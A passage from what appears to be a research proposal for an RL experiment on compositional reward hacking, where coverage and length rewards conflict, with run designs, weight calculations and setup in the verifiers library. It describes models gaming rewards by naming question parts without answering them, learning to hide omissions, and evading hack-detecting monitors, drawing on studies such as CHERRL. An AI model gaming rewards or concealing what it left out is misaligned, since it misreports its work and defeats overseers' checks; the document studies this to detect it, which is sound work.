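A further check uses indifference points. If people prefer outcome C to B and B to A, there is some probability *p* at which B for certain is as good as a gamble that gives C with probability *p* and A otherwise. With *G* as the score of each outcome,

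G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A).

For example, if a successful drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the chance of success, *p*, is 0.9. Driving is then worthwhile even if almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues converted each of the nine rewards into kilometres per collision and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, driving was worthwhile at a crash rate about 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

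The same calculation can help choose the weights. Let length have a weight of 1 and coverage a weight of *c*, with a limit of 60. An empty response earns 1, a two-part response *c*/2 + 1 and a full response *c*. When *c* is above 2, the reward is indifferent between a certain two-part response and a gamble on a full or an empty one at

p = c / (2(c − 1)).

At *c* = 3 this is 75%. The experimenter could ask people how likely a full response would have to be for them to give up a guaranteed half response. If they say 60%, the matching weight is 6. If they say 40%, no weight matches, because *p* never falls below one half. These people value half the answers at less than half of a full response, so a coverage score that gives every part equal credit doesn't match their preferences.

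These answers also give the study the outside evidence it needs of what the designer prefers. The experimenter should fix the weights and write down the predictions before training. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards until the trained system behaved well. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the training method and run length used to tune it.

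### Setting up the rewards in verifiers

Verifiers, Prime Intellect's library for training environments, already combines scores in the way the test needs. In the older version, described in Prime Intellect's *Environments*, a designer writes several reward functions and gives each a weight, and the final reward is the weighted sum.

The guide's example, which only illustrates the syntax, combines coverage with length. One function returns the share of required keywords in the response and has a weight of 1. The other returns 1 for a response under 500 characters and 0.5 for a longer one, with a weight of 0.1. With four keywords, missing one lowers the reward by 0.25, while exceeding the limit lowers it by only 0.05, so the reward favors coverage over brevity. But a response that contains only the four keywords earns the maximum of 1.1, which shows how naturally the naming flaw arises.

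In verifiers, a rubric is a set of reward functions that run in order and can share results. If the length function runs after the coverage function, it can look up the coverage score and give its point only if coverage is full. Both functions should be in the same rubric, because separate rubrics run in parallel. A function with a weight of zero appears in the logs without affecting training.

Prime Intellect rewrote the library in July 2026 and stopped maintaining the old code, according to its *verifiers v1*, so a new experiment should use the new version. In the current edition of Prime Intellect's *Environments*, the designer marks each scoring function of a task as a reward or a metric, and the library only records metrics. Prime Intellect's guide to writing tasks explains that rewards still have weights, which a configuration file can change, even turning a zero-weight reward into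 a training signal. The experimenter can thus write every score once and create most of the runs below by changing weights, which removes one source of accidental differences between runs. The conditioned reward can be a single function that checks coverage before it returns the length point.

Either way, the final reward is one number. To normalise the terms separately, as GDPO does, the experimenter would have to change the training code to use the individual scores.

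### The runs

| Run | Coverage check | Word limit | Coverage weight to length weight | Responses with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | Strict | None | 1 to 0 | Answer all four parts |
| Length alone | None | 60 | 0 to 1 | Anything up to 60 words |
| No conflict | Strict | 180 | 1 to 1 | Answer all four parts |
| Conflict | Strict | 60 | 1 to 1 | Answer two parts |
| Conflict, more weight on coverage | Strict | 60 | 3 to 1 | Answer all four parts |
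| Lenient coverage alone | Lenient | None | 1 to 0 | Answer or name all four |
| Lenient, no conflict | Lenient | 180 | 1 to 1 | Answer or name all four |
| Lenient, conflict | Lenient | 60 | 1 to 1 | Name all four, answer at most one |
| Conditioned | Strict | 60 | 1 to 1 | Answer all four parts |
| Conditioned, lenient | Lenient | 60 | 1 to 1 | Name all four, answer at most one |

The runs without conflict use a limit of 180 words instead of 120 because response lengths vary. If full responses average 120 words, many will exceed a limit of 120, and naming would still have an advantage.

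Naming a part without answering it counts as a compositional hack if it becomes more common in the lenient run with conflict but not in the two lenient runs without conflict. If it also becomes more common when lenient coverage is the only reward term, conciseness isn't the cause, and naming may simply be easier for the model than answering.

The strict run without conflict is as important for comparison as the untrained model, because a model can improve during training and still score lower than it would have without the conflict. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding a bonus for irrelevant features, using an environment they call CHERRL. In one run with a bonus for particular words, the model's score on the medical benchmark HealthBench rose from 42.8 before training to 44.4, but the same model reached 47.4 without the bonus.

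The run on length alone can fail for reasons unrelated to the question being tested. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. Its only reward was minus the distance from that length. Very early in training, the model began filling all 256 allowed tokens with random numbers. All eight responses to each prompt were then equally long, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving. The post calls this reward hacking, but it is better described as a training collapse, because the responses scored terribly on the reward. Someone tracking only average length might have misinterpreted the failure, but the spread of rewards within groups shows the problem immediately.

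Each of the ten rows needs several random seeds, and five seeds per row makes 50 runs. The experimenter could add weight ratios of 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.5 at a limit of 60 to locate the point where behaviour flips, which would take another 20 runs. If every run cost $0.64, as Prime Intellect's run with the hidden keyword did, all 70 runs would cost about $45. The passages make these prompts longer, so the real cost would probably be higher, but still small.

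### Where the behaviour flips

At a limit of 60 words with the strict check, the calculation predicts that responses will answer two parts when coverage has less than twice the weight of length, and four parts when it has more. The experimenter should plot the average number of parts answered against the weight ratio and compare the ratio where the number changes with the calculated one, using the measured front instead of the assumed 30 words per part. The plot should also show how often individual responses answer each number of parts, because a middling average can come from a mixture of extremes.

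GRPO's normalisation largely cancels the size of the weights, as in the original example, so the speed of the change should depend little on how far the ratio is from 2. CHERRL provides some support for this. The share of responses with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the formatting bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

### Tracking each term

Total reward alone does not show how the two terms trade off, so the logs should also contain the mean of each term, its standard deviation within each group, the correlation between the terms, and each term's correlation with the advantage. In a group of two-part and four-part responses at equal weights, coverage has a correlation of −1 with the advantage. The next update is therefore likely to reduce coverage, even if average coverage has not yet fallen. The experimenter can test how useful this warning is by checking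 how well the correlation predicts the change in coverage over the following steps.

It is also useful to record how many groups have no variation in coverage, because length alone determines the update for those groups. *FrogNano* removes groups in which all attempts have the same task result before it takes length into account. An extra run could use the same filter, but the filter would also remove groups in which every response answers all four parts and some are shorter than others. Those groups are the best examples for teaching a model to be concise without skipping parts.

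### A reader who sees only the response

The main held-out measure should be whether someone can use the response. A reader receives the four questions and the model's response, but not the passage, and writes down the answers. The score is the share of answers that match the passage. The reader could be a language model not used in training, with people checking a sample. A response that only names the parts would score zero. So would a response that gives correct details without making clear which question each one answers, even though the strict check might accept it.

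The gap between training coverage and the reader's score then indicates hacking. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking by tracking the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that use the shortcut. Onset is the first step at which both smoothed curves exceed their thresholds. Since any threshold is partly arbitrary, they try 12 pairs of thresholds, take the most common onset step and report the full range. The range was narrow for a self-praise bonus (steps 478 to 492) but wider for a formatting bonus (steps 301 to 443).

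In CHERRL, both curves measure how common the shortcut is, because the gap is the size of the bonus multiplied by the share of all responses that earn it. With a larger bonus, the gap reaches a fixed threshold at a lower share. In the four-part test, the gap would come from a separate reader, so it would provide information that the other curve doesn't. This gap won't start at exactly zero, because the reader and the check will disagree about some honest responses, so the experimenter should subtract the gap measured before training.

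The experimenter should report the reader's score over all responses, including flagged ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* measures ability by the share of games a model wins when it does not hack. Most of the models it tested hacked more on harder games, so the games without hacks may be easier than average, and the measure could overstate ability. A score over only unflagged responses would have the same problem if the model named parts mostly when the passage was hard to follow.

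The runs could also show whether hacking can be detected without the reader. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs without the clean scores and asked it to find when hacking began. Over six runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, each missed three of the six hacks. Each CHERRL run contains one planted bias, and Wang and colleagues leave combinations to future work, so a hack that needs two reward terms would be a new test for such monitors.

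### Whether the model admits what it left out

If a length limit leaves room for only two of four answers, the most honest short response contains two answers and a note that the other two are missing. The experimenter should therefore record how often incomplete responses include such a note.

The word limit can penalize a model for disclosing what it left out. Adding the seven-word note "Parts three and four omitted for length" to two 30-word answers brings the response to 67 words, and at a limit of 60 the reward drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Training would then teach the model to hide omissions, even though the reward has no term for disclosure. At a limit of 70, the note fits but a third 30-word answer still doesn't, so the note doesn't change the reward. Comparing the two limits would show whether the model hides omissions only when disclosing them lowers its reward.

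### Questions without a conflict

Training on conflicts can change behaviour elsewhere, as when a model penalised for errors on hard questions stopped answering easy ones. The evaluation should therefore include questions with one or two parts, and four-part questions that need ten words per part, because complete answers to all of these fit within 60 words.

The short four-part questions are the most informative. If the model answers all four parts, it has learned something like a word limit. If it still answers only two, it has learned to skip parts, even when a complete answer would be concise. A variant of the main run could include conflicts in only a tenth of the training prompts, which is closer to how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in practice.

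### Competing explanations

Suppose the model answers two parts, as predicted, when the limit is 60 and the weights are equal. The reward explains this result, but other causes could also produce it.

The model might not be able to answer the other two parts. Asking for each part in a separate prompt would show whether it can. Asking the untrained model directly for a two-part response and a naming response within 60 words also helps. In CHERRL, the model could produce the rewarded format on request only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features, and the format also spread most slowly once hacking began.

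The model's starting habits might matter more than the reward weights. If a model that answers four parts in 120 words drops one part, its reward falls from 1 to 0.75, because 90 words still exceed the limit. It has to drop two at once to gain anything. If 1% of its responses are within the limit, only about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain one. Such a model might keep answering four parts when two would earn more. The experimenter could fine-tune one copy to write briefly and another to write fully, then train both on the same reward. If the copies end up behaving differently, the reward's optimum alone doesn't explain the outcome.

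A difference in spread between the two reward terms could also explain why a model answers two parts instead of four. Between two-part and four-part responses, the length score varies twice as much as the coverage score, so it has more influence on a plain sum. The predicted switch to four-part responses therefore occurs when coverage has twice the weight of length. Normalising each term separately removes the difference in spread and moves the switch to equal weights. If coverage has 1.5 times the weight of length, ordinary GRPO should lead to two-part responses, and separate normalisation should lead to four-part responses. If both methods lead to two-part responses, spread is not the explanation.

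Under Prime Intellect's account of competing gradients, naming should spread sooner when honest answers can no longer raise the score. A test could train two copies of the model with the same lenient reward and similar starting rates of naming, one with nearly full coverage at the start and the other with room to improve. If naming consistently spread sooner in the first copy, that would support the account.

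The model could also just be following instructions. If the prompt states the 60-word limit, answering only two of the four parts may be a reasonable response to a request that can't be met in full. The main runs should ask for a concise response to all four parts without stating a word limit, and a smaller set should state it. Another small set could forbid the model from mentioning a part without answering it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, explicit bans on hacking reduced it in all five models tested but didn't eliminate it.

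When a response looks like a hack, a method from Knox and colleagues can show whether the reward encouraged it. The experimenter edits the response just enough to remove the fault, then scores it again. Replacing two of the four vague sentences with real answers makes the response 80 words long and lowers its reward under the lenient check from 2 to 1. Replacing only one leaves the reward at 2, so the reward doesn't explain why a model would answer none instead of one.

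### Choosing a model and reading a null result

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model is the obvious one to start with because Prime Intellect offered free training on it. But a model that small may often miss the right details in a passage, in which case the run that rewards coverage alone would fail too. A model of 3 or 4 billion parameters would be a sensible second choice.

The model family may matter as much as the size. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried hacking over from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Yet the model that hacked in six of CHERRL's eight settings was also a Qwen 3 model, so the task matters too. If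 naming never appears in one family, the experimenter should try another before concluding that the reward is safe.

A follow-up that takes fewer resources is to fine-tune the model on a few naming responses until it produces them about 1% of the time, then repeat the lenient run with conflict. If naming spreads, the original model had not found it. If naming dies out despite having the highest reward, something in the training is suppressing it, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model would be the first thing to vary.
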